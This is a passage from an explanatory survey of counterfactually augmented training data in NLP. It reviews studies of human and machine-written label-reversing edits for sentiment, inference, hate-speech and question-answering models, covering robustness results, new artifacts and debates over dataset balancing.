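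They also used an existing test that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase doesn't change the correct answer, but it may lead a model that associates negation with contradiction to the wrong answer. On this test, the models trained with revisions did worse even than those trained on the 1,700 originals. The revisions may have strengthened the association, since editors often added "no" to create a contradiction. On most of the other diagnostic tests, the two larger training sets gave similar results.

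### How far the results conflict

Both papers find that training with revisions works better than training on the originals alone. Both also compare revisions with an equal number of ordinary examples, so the choice of comparison can't explain why their results conflict. But one paper uses BERT and simpler classifiers on sentiment, and the other uses RoBERTa on inference.

In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same models on both tasks, which makes it possible to separate the two differences. The table compares training on ordinary examples with training on an equally large set that includes the 2019 revisions. SST-2 is another collection of film-review sentences, and the MNLI figures are averages over its two validation sets.

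| Test data | BERT: ordinary / with revisions | RoBERTa: ordinary / with revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 86.4 / 86.4 | 87.1 / 88.5 |
| Yelp | 91.0 / 89.9 | 94.0 / 92.2 |
| Twitter | 81.7 / 83.3 | 81.4 / 83.4 |
| SST-2 | 82.6 / 85.7 | 86.0 / 86.5 |
| MNLI | 58.4 / 59.7 | 70.8 / 70.6 |
| Added negation | 41.0 / 35.4 | 52.5 / 45.8 |
| Word overlap | 50.8 / 54.7 | 61.8 / 64.8 |

The RoBERTa results on inference match those of Huang and colleagues, with no gain on MNLI and a clear loss on negation. Revisions did help on the word-overlap test, which checks whether a model judges a pair by how many words its sentences share. Training on revisions therefore seems to make the model rely less on word overlap but more on negation words.

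On sentiment, the advantage is much smaller here than in the 2021 paper, where BERT gained 3.3 points on Amazon, 10.2 on Twitter and 2.3 on Yelp. Here it gained nothing on Amazon and 1.6 points on Twitter, and lost 1.1 on Yelp. The main reason seems to be a better baseline, since BERT trained on ordinary reviews scored 81.7% on Twitter here and 72.6% in the 2021 paper. The two teams may have used different samples of the test data, but more careful training of the baseline probably explains part of the difference.

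Averaged over the four sentiment tests, training on revisions raised accuracy by 0.9 points for BERT and 0.5 for RoBERTa, while accuracy on Twitter varied by up to 3 points between runs. The results therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Simple classifiers gain several points on sentiment, pretrained models gain little, and on inference the gains and losses roughly cancel. The BoolQ experiments of Khashabi and colleagues are consistent with this, as they showed little or no benefit when an edit cost as much as a new question. One proposed explanation for the poor results is that the editors made too few kinds of edit.

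### Sexism, hate speech and fact checking

In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to sexist and hateful posts. They kept the training sets equal in size by replacing a quarter to a half of the originals with revisions. The scores below are BERT's macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

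| Task | Same source: originals / with revisions | New source: originals / with revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 / 0.85 | 0.83 / 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.56 / 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.63 / 0.66 |

Training on the revisions lowered every score on data from the training source but raised every score on data from other sources. In a simpler, word-based classifier, words about emotion, gender and identity replaced words such as "script" and "football" among the top features.

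The largest gain is in sexism detection, where the revisions all go in one direction, from sexist to harmless. For example, "Females should not commentate on sport" becomes "AI should not commentate on sport". Editors changed a gender word in 79% of the revisions. A model trained on such data can easily learn to treat any mention of women as a sign of sexism.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested for this mistake on harmful and harmless posts that mention gender or identity. After training with revisions, BERT wrongly flagged 37% of the harmless posts as sexist, compared with 16% after training on originals. It also missed fewer sexist posts, 33% instead of 64%. The average of the two error rates fell from 40% to 35%, but the model became much more likely to flag any post that mentioned gender. A platform using it would delete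 more posts by people describing abuse they had received.

In one exception, training on revisions reduced BERT's false alarms about hate speech from 24% to 8% on HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech detectors. The model stopped flagging sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". The hate-speech revisions were more varied than those for sexism, with 55% changing an emotional word and 23% an identity term. False alarms on HateCheck were highest when Sen and colleagues trained only on edits to gender or identity words. For hate speech, mixing these edits with other kinds reduced false alarms without lowering F1.

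*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) draws its fact-checking data from more than 100,000 Wikipedia revisions that changed a fact, instead of edits written for training. A claim can appear with two nearly identical pieces of evidence, only one of which supports it. Training on these pairs and similar synthetic ones raised accuracy by 10% on adversarial fact-checking tests and by 6% on adversarial inference tests. These tests are designed to catch models that miss small differences, so the gains may not extend to ordinary claims.

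### Using the pairs as pairs

Standard training shuffles the examples, so a model never learns which revision belongs to which original. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, add a term to the training loss that uses this information. Let xᵢ and xⱼ be the lists of numbers that represent an original and its revision, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the network's output at xᵢ, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest. The extra term is

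L = 1 − gᵢ · (xⱼ − xᵢ) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖).

The added loss term is zero when the gradient points straight from the original to the revision. The usual loss only trains the model to give the right answer at each of the two points, while this term also shapes the decision boundary between them.

With small networks, gradient supervision beat plain training with revisions by 0.8 points on Amazon, 2.3 on Twitter and 1.4 on Yelp. On MNLI, accuracy was 46.0% after training on originals, 42.4% after adding revisions, and 46.8% with revisions and gradient supervision.

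Teney and colleagues also paired examples at random to test whether the pairing mattered. On Amazon reviews, accuracy fell to chance, so the correct pairs were essential there. On MNLI, random pairs still gave 45.7% accuracy, so most of the recovery there didn't depend on matching each revision to its original.

Qiu and colleagues use the pairs differently, to correct a weakness in the usual cross-entropy loss. Suppose a classifier adds a contribution from the words an editor revised, w_r·x_r, to one from the words the editor left alone, w_c·x_c. The second contribution is identical in the original and the revision, so it can't help distinguish them. Training can separate the two most easily by increasing w_r, and the model may end up giving too little weight to context. It might then classify "This movie is not that good" based on the word "good".

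Their method, PairCFR, adds a contrastive loss, which makes the model's internal representations similar for examples with the same label and different for examples with different labels. For an example i and another example p with the same label, the loss is

−log [ exp(sᵢₚ/τ) / ( exp(sᵢₚ/τ) + Σₙ exp(sᵢₙ/τ) ) ],

averaged over all such p in the batch, the group of examples that the model processes together. Here s is the cosine similarity of two representations, τ is a constant, and n runs over the examples with a different label. These include i's own revisions, which differ from it in a few words, and unrelated texts, which differ in many. Separating i from the unrelated texts requires attention to more than the edited words.

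The table gives RoBERTa's average accuracy on out-of-distribution data, using the four sentiment tests above and five inference tests.

| Training of RoBERTa | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 87.1 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary examples, contrastive loss (better of two methods) | 89.5 | 65.9 |
| With revisions | 87.7 | 63.8 |
| With revisions, gradient supervision | 88.2 | 65.1 |
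| With revisions, PairCFR | 89.9 | 66.8 |

With RoBERTa, PairCFR gave the best result on both tasks, but contrastive training without revisions came within 0.4 points on sentiment and 0.9 on inference. So much of RoBERTa's improvement comes from the contrastive loss and only a little from the revisions. The revisions helped BERT more on inference, where PairCFR scored 55.6% and the better contrastive method without revisions scored 52.4%.

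In another experiment, the language model T5 averaged 64.5% after training on 8,300 inference pairs with revisions, compared with 61.2% after training on 20,000 ordinary pairs. Almost all of that advantage comes from the word-overlap test, where T5 scored 67.1% with the revisions and 52.9% with the ordinary pairs. On MNLI, the advantage was less than a point.

The harm on negation may depend partly on the training procedure. When Qiu and colleagues kept the usual loss but put each revision in the same batch as its original, RoBERTa's accuracy on the negation test rose from 45.8% to 54.4%, slightly above its score with ordinary pairs. BERT and T5 showed no comparable rise.

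BERT's average rose from 53.9% to 55.6% when Qiu and colleagues left neutral pairs out of the contrastive loss, perhaps because a neutral hypothesis can be about almost anything, so neutral examples have little in common. *SALAD* (2025), a later contrastive method that uses revisions written by a language model, also leaves out the neutral label.

### Tests on larger models

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. *Macro* (2026) describes training a larger model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, on originals and machine-written revisions, but its test data come from the original datasets, so the experiment doesn't show whether the revisions help on data from new sources.

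*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* also trains models on machine-written revisions, in several languages, and tests them on revisions written by people. The models generally improved at classifying texts by topic but got worse at inference. The decline in inference was consistent in English, although training on several languages at once helped in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. This difference between tasks resembles the earlier one between sentiment and inference.

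*COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) comes closest to repeating the equal-size comparison on a recent language model. It studies distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student is the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and the teacher is the 7-billion-parameter version. The student is trained on only 16 to 256 questions, each with a passage. In one condition, half of these examples are revisions in which GPT-4o mini has changed the passage so that it supports a different answer.

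On three question-answering datasets from other sources, training on revisions raised the student model's average F1 from 57.1 to 57.8. With only 16 training examples, it lowered F1 on all three. The gain was larger, from 49.2 to 53.6, on test passages where a program had replaced the answer with another of the same type, an edit much like those in the training data.

Even the small gain on new sources may overstate how much the revisions help. The ordinary training examples were those the teacher was least certain about, and Kehelella and Dutta themselves found that students learn poorly from such examples. The set with revisions contained only half as many of them, which alone may explain the gain. Randomly chosen ordinary questions would make a fairer comparison.

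## Too few kinds of edit, and new artifacts

An editor can reverse a label by changing only some of the text that decides it, and two editors of the same 2019 film review often changed different parts. Joshi and He (2021) argue in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that a model trained on revisions can learn to ignore the relevant text that editors leave unchanged, which would explain why revisions helped so little on inference.

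In their example, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis, that two children near her are eating something, follows from the premise. An editor then changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis, so that it contradicts the premise. If a word-counting classifier trains on just these two examples, it gives weight only to "eating" and "drinking", because every other word occurs once with each label. Changing "two" to "three" would also contradict the premise, but this classifier gives numbers no weight.

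### Why unedited evidence looks spurious

Joshi and He describe the effect with a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1, and it shifts the average of two groups of features:

x_r = yμ_r + noise
x_s = yμ_s + noise

The robust features, x_r, relate to the label in the same way in all data, but the spurious features, x_s, may relate to it differently in new data. Least-squares regression on ordinary examples can't separate the two groups, so it gives weight to both.

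An ideal edit moves all the robust features to the average of the opposite class. As in Kaushik's 2021 model, the unedited spurious features then stop predicting the label, and the regression recovers the robust rule. But if editors change only some of the robust features, the robust features they leave unchanged also stop predicting the label. The regression gives those features zero weight, so it ignores real evidence along with the spurious cues. Kaushik's model had only one causal feature, so an edit could not change some causal features and leave others.

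Training on incomplete edits can therefore increase a model's error. Suppose the spurious features are as strong in the training data as all the robust ones together. Then, by Proposition 1 in the paper, training with edits gives a larger error than training without them if the editors change less than about 76.7% of the robust signal. This error is measured on new data in which the spurious features are unrelated to the label.

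That threshold is too high, because the published proof leaves out part of the correlation between edited and unedited features. With the missing term restored, the error is (1 − m) / (2(1 + m)) after training with edits and 1/6 without them, and the two are equal at m = 1/2. The conclusion still holds, but editors need to cover only half of the signal.

### Training on one edit type

To test this on real data, Joshi and He sorted the revised SNLI pairs and the edited BoolQ questions by edit type. The counts include the originals.

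| Edit type | Example | SNLI | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a phrase | saw → had just met | 2,760 | 1,866 |
| Replacing a word | swimming → running | 1,568 | 1,737 |
| Insertion | the man → the tall man | 1,462 | 536 |
| Deletion | the lazy person → the person | 562 | 44 |
| Changing a quantity | many children → three children | 344 | 414 |
| Negation | is → is not | 200 | 683 |

They trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI originals and 700 edits of one type, then tested it on each type of edit separately. The baseline was trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. All figures are accuracies averaged over five runs.

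| Training data | Word | Insertion | Phrase | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions gave 79.3% on insertions but 67.8% on word replacements, where training on ordinary pairs gave 75.2%. Training on phrase replacements hurt performance on other kinds of edit less, probably because the category is broad and overlaps with several others.

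The damage from word replacements may have been an accident of sampling. The paper's appendix repeats the experiment with five different samples of training pairs, and training on word replacements beat training on ordinary pairs for all six edit types. Training on insertions still did worse than training on ordinary pairs, scoring 71.1% against 75.1% on word replacements and 57.8% against 66.8% on negation, though the negation test has only 80 examples. When edits made up a tenth of 7,000 training pairs, even insertions did no clear harm.

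On BoolQ, training on one type of edit mostly improved accuracy on the others. Joshi and He replaced 683 of 9,427 ordinary training questions with edited ones. Training on word replacements raised accuracy on changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8% and on insertions from 57.1% to 66.8%. Training on negations lowered accuracy on word and phrase replacements by 2 to 3 points, about as much as results varied between runs.

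*Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) reports a similar result with machine-written questions. Some edits change whom or what a question refers to, and others change what the question asks about them. Among questions whose originals the model answered correctly, training on the first kind of edit raised accuracy on the second from 52.9% to 59.6%, and training on the second raised accuracy on the first from 64.7% to 73.3%.

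Those test edits came from the same program as the training edits. On the experts' contrast sets for Quoref, training on each kind of edit alone lowered the score, from 44.9% to 40.5% and 43.1%, while training on the full mixture raised it to 48.9%. The mixture was also larger, so variety may not be the only reason for the gain.

### More types, more data and better models

Joshi and He then kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added one edit type at a time, starting with insertions. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types, and with all six it was higher than after training on ordinary SNLI pairs. This is their most direct evidence that variety helps on new data. However, insertions were the most harmful type in their other tests, so part of the rise may come from training on fewer insertions.

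If variety is what matters, more revisions should help only as long as they bring new kinds of change. On MNLI, training on revisions beat training on ordinary pairs only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, the models trained on ordinary pairs kept improving and did better. When models trained on BoolQ were tested on MultiRC questions, the two kinds of training data gave about equal results at 1,000 examples, and adding more revisions made the results worse. Joshi and He suspect that the model had adapted too closely to a few types of edit.

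Edits seem most useful where labeled text is scarce. On biomedical questions, *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* reports an F1 of 42.9 after training on 1,000 ordinary questions, 44.6 after adding 1,000 machine-written edits, and 45.9 with 2,000 ordinary questions and no edits. Adding the edits gave more than half the gain of adding the same number of ordinary questions.

The advantage also depends on the model. BERT scored about the same on MNLI after training with revisions (60.2%) as after training on ordinary pairs (59.7%), but RoBERTa scored lower with revisions (70.0%) than without (73.8%). Joshi and He suggest that a model with better pretraining can already pick up rare but relevant cues from ordinary SNLI pairs, so it has less to gain from edits. The size of RoBERTa's loss is uncertain because Qiu and colleagues later found almost no loss in a similar comparison.

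### Artifacts that editors add

In the revised SNLI data, two of the best-known artifacts became stronger. Joshi and He found that most hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't" were contradictions in the original data, and that the share was even higher once revisions were included. The share of entailments also rose among pairs in which the premise contained more than 90% of the hypothesis's words, probably because reusing the premise's words is a quick way to create an entailment.

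The models learned the stronger link with negation. On the "and false is not true" test, accuracy was 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs and 49.6% after training with revisions. That phrase is artificial, so Joshi and He also tested the models on MNLI pairs that have a negation in the hypothesis but are not contradictions. Accuracy on those pairs fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

There is no such evidence of harm for word overlap. Both models were right on fewer than 10% of the test pairs in which the sentences share most of their words but the first does not entail the second, so the test could hardly show a decline. In Qiu's experiments, revisions improved results on a word-overlap test.

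Film reviews have the same problem. Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) found in *CORE* that the human revisions from 2019 contain several words strongly tied to one label, and more such words than a set of machine-written edits of the same reviews.

### Should any single word predict the label?

Which of these ties count as faults depends on what a good dataset should look like. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a strict view. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should say anything about the label. With two labels, this means

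p(y | xᵢ) = ½

for every word xᵢ. "Amazing" does occur more often in positive reviews, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. A model that relies on the word alone has learned how often reviewers use it, not how its meaning combines with the rest of the sentence.

Real datasets depart from this ideal because people write or select the examples. In Gardner and colleagues' model, a writer draws examples from a perfectly balanced source but rejects, with probability r, each negative example that contains a certain word. Among the remaining examples with that word, the share of positive ones is 1 / (2 − r).

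Collecting more data in the same way leaves this share unchanged and makes it easier to detect. The usual test statistic for n examples with an observed share p̂ is

z = (p̂ − ½) / √(¼ / n).

A share of 55% gives z = 1 with 100 examples, which could easily be chance, but z = 10 with 10,000. In SNLI, where the balanced share is one third, the corresponding test flags many common words whose share differs only slightly from that, such as "for", "to" and "near".

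Models seem to learn these slight associations between words and labels. Gardner and colleagues tested a model trained on SNLI by giving it a single word as its whole input. Its average probability for entailment was 14.7 points higher for the 50 words most closely associated with that label than for the 50 least associated with it. The effect may differ in full sentences.

### When edits remove the tie

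Suppose that 100 positive and 100 negative reviews contain "amazing", and that the writer discards half of the negative ones (r = 0.5). That leaves 100 positive and 50 negative reviews, or 67% positive. Editors now rewrite all 150 but keep the word. The result depends on how often they reverse the label:

| Labels reversed | Edited reviews: positive / negative | Positive share, edited reviews | Positive share, originals and edits together |
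|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 50 | 67% | 67% |
| Half | 75 / 75 | 50% | 58% |
| All | 50 / 100 | 33% | 50% |

The general formula for the edited reviews is

p(positive | word) = [1 − r(s − es + e/2)] / (2 − r).

Among edited texts that contain the word, s is the probability that the edit reversed the label, and e is the probability that the editor added the word. In the table, e is zero. Gardner and colleagues show that the result is ½ in only three cases: the data had no bias to begin with (r = 0), the editors reverse half of the labels (s = ½), or the editors add the word to every text that lacked it and remove it from every text that had it (e = 1). No editor could meet the third condition for every word and still write sensible text, so Gardner and colleagues advise reversing the label about half the time.

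This advice is for edited data used without the originals. When a team trains on both together, reversing every label, as Kaushik's editors did, balances the untouched words exactly. Reversing only half the labels leaves some of the bias in place, as the last column shows.

The formula also assumes that the decision to change a word is independent of the decision to change the label, which is rarely true of human editors. For example, an editor who adds "no" mainly when aiming for a contradiction creates a correlation between the word and that label, even in data that had none. Gardner and colleagues accept that no human edits will meet the assumption, and offer their result as a guideline for monitoring editors.

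They applied it to two of the contrast sets from 2020. In BoolQ, the median word had an s of 0.43, and almost no word in the edited questions had a detectable tie to an answer. In IMDb, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many tied words as the originals. These results fit the theory, although 339 BoolQ questions are too few to reveal weak ties.

### The dispute over balancing

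Eisenstein replies that language almost never meets the strict standard, even when nobody has introduced a bias. In his toy grammar, a restaurant review has a verb phrase ("was" or "wasn't") and an adjective ("delicious" or "disappointing"). If one sentence in ten has a negation, whatever its sentiment, 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive. Both parts would be uninformative about sentiment only if exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones had a negation, so people would have to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious".

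Even in such perfectly balanced data, changing "delicious" to "disappointing" would still reverse the sentiment, so balance doesn't reveal which words matter. Eisenstein would remove only correlations that are spurious in the causal sense, such as the one between "pizza" and positive sentiment.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept for the sake of argument that single words should not predict the label, and show that balancing them isn't enough. Suppose a training set has four texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, but a model can still memorise the four word pairs. If it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will get "not very good" wrong.

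Balancing word pairs as well would require adding a second "very good" with a negative label, and doing the same for the others, so a model would have nothing left to learn. In general, a dataset balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text contains no information about the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate degree of balance would remove all the spurious patterns and keep the useful ones.

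Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that such a balance is desirable. People fill in what a text leaves out with default assumptions, for example that someone who gets a present is happy. A model that has unlearned every default would be worse at understanding ordinary text. They make an exception for social stereotypes and agree that partial balancing can improve results on new data.

As alternatives to more balancing, they recommend training on text with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, fine-tuning less on large datasets, and letting models decline to answer. A RoBERTa sentiment classifier they tested labeled the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" positive with 99.99% confidence, though it could be praise or complaint.

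Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested balancing on a large scale. They weighted the training examples, without editing the text, so that thousands of words became less predictive of the label. In a set of question pairs from Quora, the words' average deviation from balance fell from 0.154 to 0.047. Models trained on the weighted data were still significantly more accurate when a word appeared with its usual label than when it didn't. Word pairs also became more predictive of the label, and in SNLI their average deviation rose from 0.059 to 0.122.

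These results support Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument about word pairs but apply less directly to edits. In SNLI's training data, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other examples. Weighting can only make those 13 count for more, whereas editors can write hundreds of new ones.

Balancing also works better for some features than for others. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI pairs with high word overlap and equal numbers of each label. The model did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially at recognising entailment, because those pairs require other knowledge. When they ran the same test with a meaningless "!!" at the end of some hypotheses, accuracy hardly depended on whether the "!!" was there.

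### Asking editors for variety

One possible remedy for too little variety is to ask editors for more. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) reports that human editors are usually told to keep their edits small and to vary them by changing adjectives, entities and events. Gardner and colleagues suggest giving writers random words to include, and using different procedures for training and test data so that the two don't share the same patterns. Huang and colleagues suggest that experts could direct crowdworkers towards particular shortcuts.

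Dixit and colleagues had crowdworkers edit 200 MNLI examples, either unaided or after seeing related sentences that a search program had picked as likely to call for a different label. The edits made after seeing these sentences shared much less wording with the originals. Self-BLEU, a measure of overlap, fell from 0.313 to 0.092, and edit distance rose from 0.484 to 0.765.

Both measures compare an edit with its original, so they show that the changes were larger, but not that there were more kinds of change. An editor who rewrites most of a sentence is also likely to remove some of its spurious cues, and a revision cancels only the cues it leaves in place.

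The experiment also didn't test whether models learn more from the aided edits. The best evidence that they might comes from edits that programs wrote. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) found in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that looser edits of this kind trained better sentiment classifiers than human revisions did in some settings. Training on edits from Dixit's own generator also beat training on human revisions on three sentiment datasets from other sources, even though about 41% of the generator's labels were wrong. One of the three datasets consists of Yelp reviews, and the generator took some of its wording from Yelp reviews, so familiar vocabulary may explain part of that gain.

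## Edits written by machines

Experts wrote the contrast sets of 2020 by hand because a program can't reliably label its own edits unless it can already do the task. Some researchers instead edit data that already contain enough information to compute the answer after an edit. Others generate the edits first, then have people or another model label them. The choice of labeling method largely determines how many labels are wrong.

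### Computing the new answer

GQA is a set of questions about photographs. Each photograph comes with a scene graph, a record of the objects in it, their attributes and their positions relative to one another. Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs*, used these records to edit questions in three steps:

1. Match the question to one of six templates, such as "Is there X near the Y?"
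2. Replace one element, so that "Is there a fence near the puddle?" becomes "Is there a wall near the puddle?"
3. Look up the new answer in the scene graph, and drop the edit if the new question doesn't fit the picture.

The templates fit 29,000 questions, about 22% of the validation set. To check the answers, crowdworkers answered 553 original and 553 edited questions without knowing which was which. They gave the expected answer to 76.6% of the originals and 72.3% of the edits. Most of the difference came from faulty scene graphs. If a scene graph omits a wall shown in the photograph, the program computes the wrong answer.

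LXMERT, one of the best models on GQA at the time, scored 83.9% on the original questions and 67.2% on the edited versions. MAC's accuracy fell from 71% to 38% on yes/no questions where the edit changed a relation, such as "left" to "right". That is below the 50% expected from guessing, so MAC must often have repeated its old answer.

Ordinary text has no scene graph, but the new label sometimes follows logically from the edit. Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, used a hand-built grammar of English to turn sentences into representations of their meaning. A rule changes the representation, the grammar produces sentences that express the new meaning, and GPT-2 picks the most natural one. One rule adds "may" to the premise and labels the pair neutral. "Alice is driving a car" contradicts "Alice is playing piano", but "Alice may be driving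 a car" doesn't.

The method worked for only about a fifth of the pairs in SNLI and MNLI. Three experts checked 100 transformed pairs and agreed with 92% of the labels that were meant to stay the same and 76% of those meant to change. Another rule labels a pair neutral if one sentence is about the past and the other about the future, which is wrong for contradictory pairs such as "Alice died" and "Alice will be eating".

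RoBERTa, trained on ordinary MNLI pairs, correctly labeled 15.1% of the pairs with an added "may". After training on transformed pairs as well, it reached 99.1%. A model that matches the rules' labels more often than experts do has probably learned the rules, including their mistakes. Every label-changing rule in this experiment produces a neutral pair, so the edits also introduce a new artifact that the model can learn.

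### Generating first and labelling afterwards

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) separates writing the edits from labelling them. It uses GPT-2, fine-tuned on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences, each marked with its edit type. A user enters a sentence and can add a control code, such as "negation" or "insert", and blanks that show where the change should go. With the "negation" code, "It is great for kids" becomes "It is not great for kids". The model has no information about the task, so crowdworkers label its output.

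When Wu and colleagues built contrast sets from machine-written edits, they discarded the edits that kept the original label, which were 40% to 63% of the total, depending on the task. Accuracy on the remaining edits was 8.9 points lower than on the originals for sentiment and 19.3 points lower for inference. These drops were similar to those on the experts' 2020 contrast sets.

Including work that was later thrown out, labelling each inference edit took about 36 seconds, or about 10 cents at the workers' rate of $2.50 for 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues compare this with 2 minutes for a human revision, although Kaushik's own estimate was 4 minutes. The saving is smaller for anyone who needs the label to change. If 40% to 63% of the edits keep their label, each one that changes it takes 60 to 97 seconds of labelling.

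Wu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 20,000 SNLI pairs plus 1,574 extra examples, which were ordinary pairs, human revisions or Polyjuice edits. Accuracy on MNLI was about the same in all three cases, between 86.0% and 86.6%. On Kaushik's revised pairs, it was 72.8% with ordinary pairs, 73.8% with human revisions and 73.6% with Polyjuice edits. Wu and colleagues had placed the blanks on chosen patterns, such as prepositions, because random edits were no better than ordinary examples in a pilot study.

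Tailor gives the user finer control. According to *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022), it combines keywords with semantic roles, which mark who did what to whom in a sentence. Whether its edits help as training data seems to depend on how many are added. Dixit and colleagues added about 9,500 Tailor edits to MNLI, roughly 3% of the data, and accuracy on a word-overlap test rose from 68.2% to 70.7%. In *DISCO* (2022), Chen, Gao and colleagues added about 92,000 to 100,000 SNLI pairs, and accuracy on a hard part of MNLI fell from 78.0% to 64.1%. The two teams also used different models and source data, so quantity may not be the only reason their results differ.

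People don't have to label every edit. In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) had people label 10% of a set of Polyjuice edits and trained a second classifier to label the rest. This classifier takes the original, its label and the edit as input, so it can learn that adding "supposed to be" before "amazing" often reverses a review. An ordinary sentiment classifier takes only the edited review and may rely on the word "amazing". Training on the resulting data reduced errors on out-of-distribution data by 14% to 21%, about as much as training on edits labelled entirely by people.

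### Retrieval and freer rewriting

A generator with a fixed list of edit types may produce edits that lack variety, as human edits do. Dixit and colleagues' generator, CORE, takes new wording from existing text instead. A search model trained on human revisions looks through about 8 million review sentences for ones that resemble the original but express the opposite opinion. GPT-3 then edits the review, using words from the retrieved sentences, four worked examples and the instructions Kaushik gave to crowdworkers.

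Without the retrieved words, GPT-3 tended to make simple changes. On MNLI it used negation in 1,400 edits, compared with 691 when it had the words. Training on its unaided edits lowered accuracy on the word-overlap test from 68.2% to 64.4%, while training on CORE's edits raised it to 72.6%.

Nobody checked the labels before training. For inference, 40% were wrong, and about as many were wrong for film reviews. With two possible labels, random labelling would get about 50% wrong. The edits made up only about 7% of the training reviews, which limited the damage, but such noisy labels can hardly be the main source of the improvement. Much of the gain may come from new wording, since adding the retrieved sentences without editing them raised accuracy on SST-2 from 84.6% to 88.3%, compared with 90.8% for CORE's edits.

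Howard and colleagues did not keep their edits minimal. Their program extracts the topics of a review sentence, mostly nouns such as "Dreamcast" and "PS2", and requires the new sentence to mention them. It generates the new sentence with a version of GPT-2 trained only on positive text or only on negative text, depending on the target label. In one example, the original reviewer rented a Dreamcast to play a game and "can't wait to buy it for PS2". In one new version, the reviewer "can't recommend it for PS2 or Xbox". An older program that swaps words for their antonyms only changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately" at the start of the original sentence, which left it positive.

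Classifiers trained on these looser edits beat those trained on the output of two word-swapping programs on nearly every test. But one of the tests was SST-2, and Howard and colleagues had trained their versions of GPT-2 on all of it, including the test sentences. The results on other sources, such as Amazon and Yelp reviews, don't have this problem.

### A classifier as judge

In *AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), one RoBERTa classifier both chooses the words to change and checks the result. It first finds the words whose representations most affect its output. A second model, T5, fills the gaps to suit a new label. If z is a missing word, c the rest of the text and y the correct label, T5's training loss for that word is

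L = −log P(z | c, y) − α Σ log(1 − P(z | c, ŷ)),

where the sum runs over the other labels ŷ and α is a constant. The first term rewards T5 for restoring the original word when it is given the correct label. The second penalises it for restoring the same word when it is given a different label, so that it can't simply ignore the label. Finally, the classifier labels the new text, and the program keeps the text only if that label is the intended one.

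The classifier was trained on SNLI, so it has learned SNLI's artifacts too. If it treats "nobody" as proof of a contradiction, it will accept any edit that adds "nobody", whether or not the label has changed. Wen and colleagues try to limit this by editing only examples that the classifier gets right, but the classifier can get an example right because of an artifact. When the words it chose were compared with those that people had marked as reasons, the F1 was only 0.46.

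DISCO uses separate models for writing and judging. It splits an SNLI premise into phrases, replaces one phrase at a time with a blank, and asks GPT-3 to fill the blank so that the hypothesis becomes true, false or merely possible. A filter removes answers that rely on common negation words or repeat too much of the hypothesis. Then a larger classifier that specialises in inference, called the teacher, calculates

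Δ = p(l′ | P′, H) − p(l′ | P, H),

the amount by which the edit raises the probability of the target label l′. Here P is the old premise, P′ the new one and H the hypothesis. The program keeps edits with a large increase, and this produced 75,000 examples.

Chen and colleagues had three crowdworkers label each of 510 sampled pairs without seeing the originals. The majority chose the target label for 83.1% of the DISCO edits and 82.6% of Kaushik's human revisions, a difference small enough to be chance. Human editors did better when aiming for a contradiction, possibly because they could use negation. When the aim was to turn a contradiction into an entailment, 92.4% of DISCO's edits received the target label, compared with 82.3% of the human revisions.

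The table compares the checks on these methods. The percentages measure different things, so they are only a rough guide to which labels are more reliable.

| Edits | Who or what decides the new label | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| GQA questions | Scene graph | People gave the computed answer to 72.3% (76.6% for originals) |
| LIT | Logical rules | Experts agreed with 76% of changed labels |
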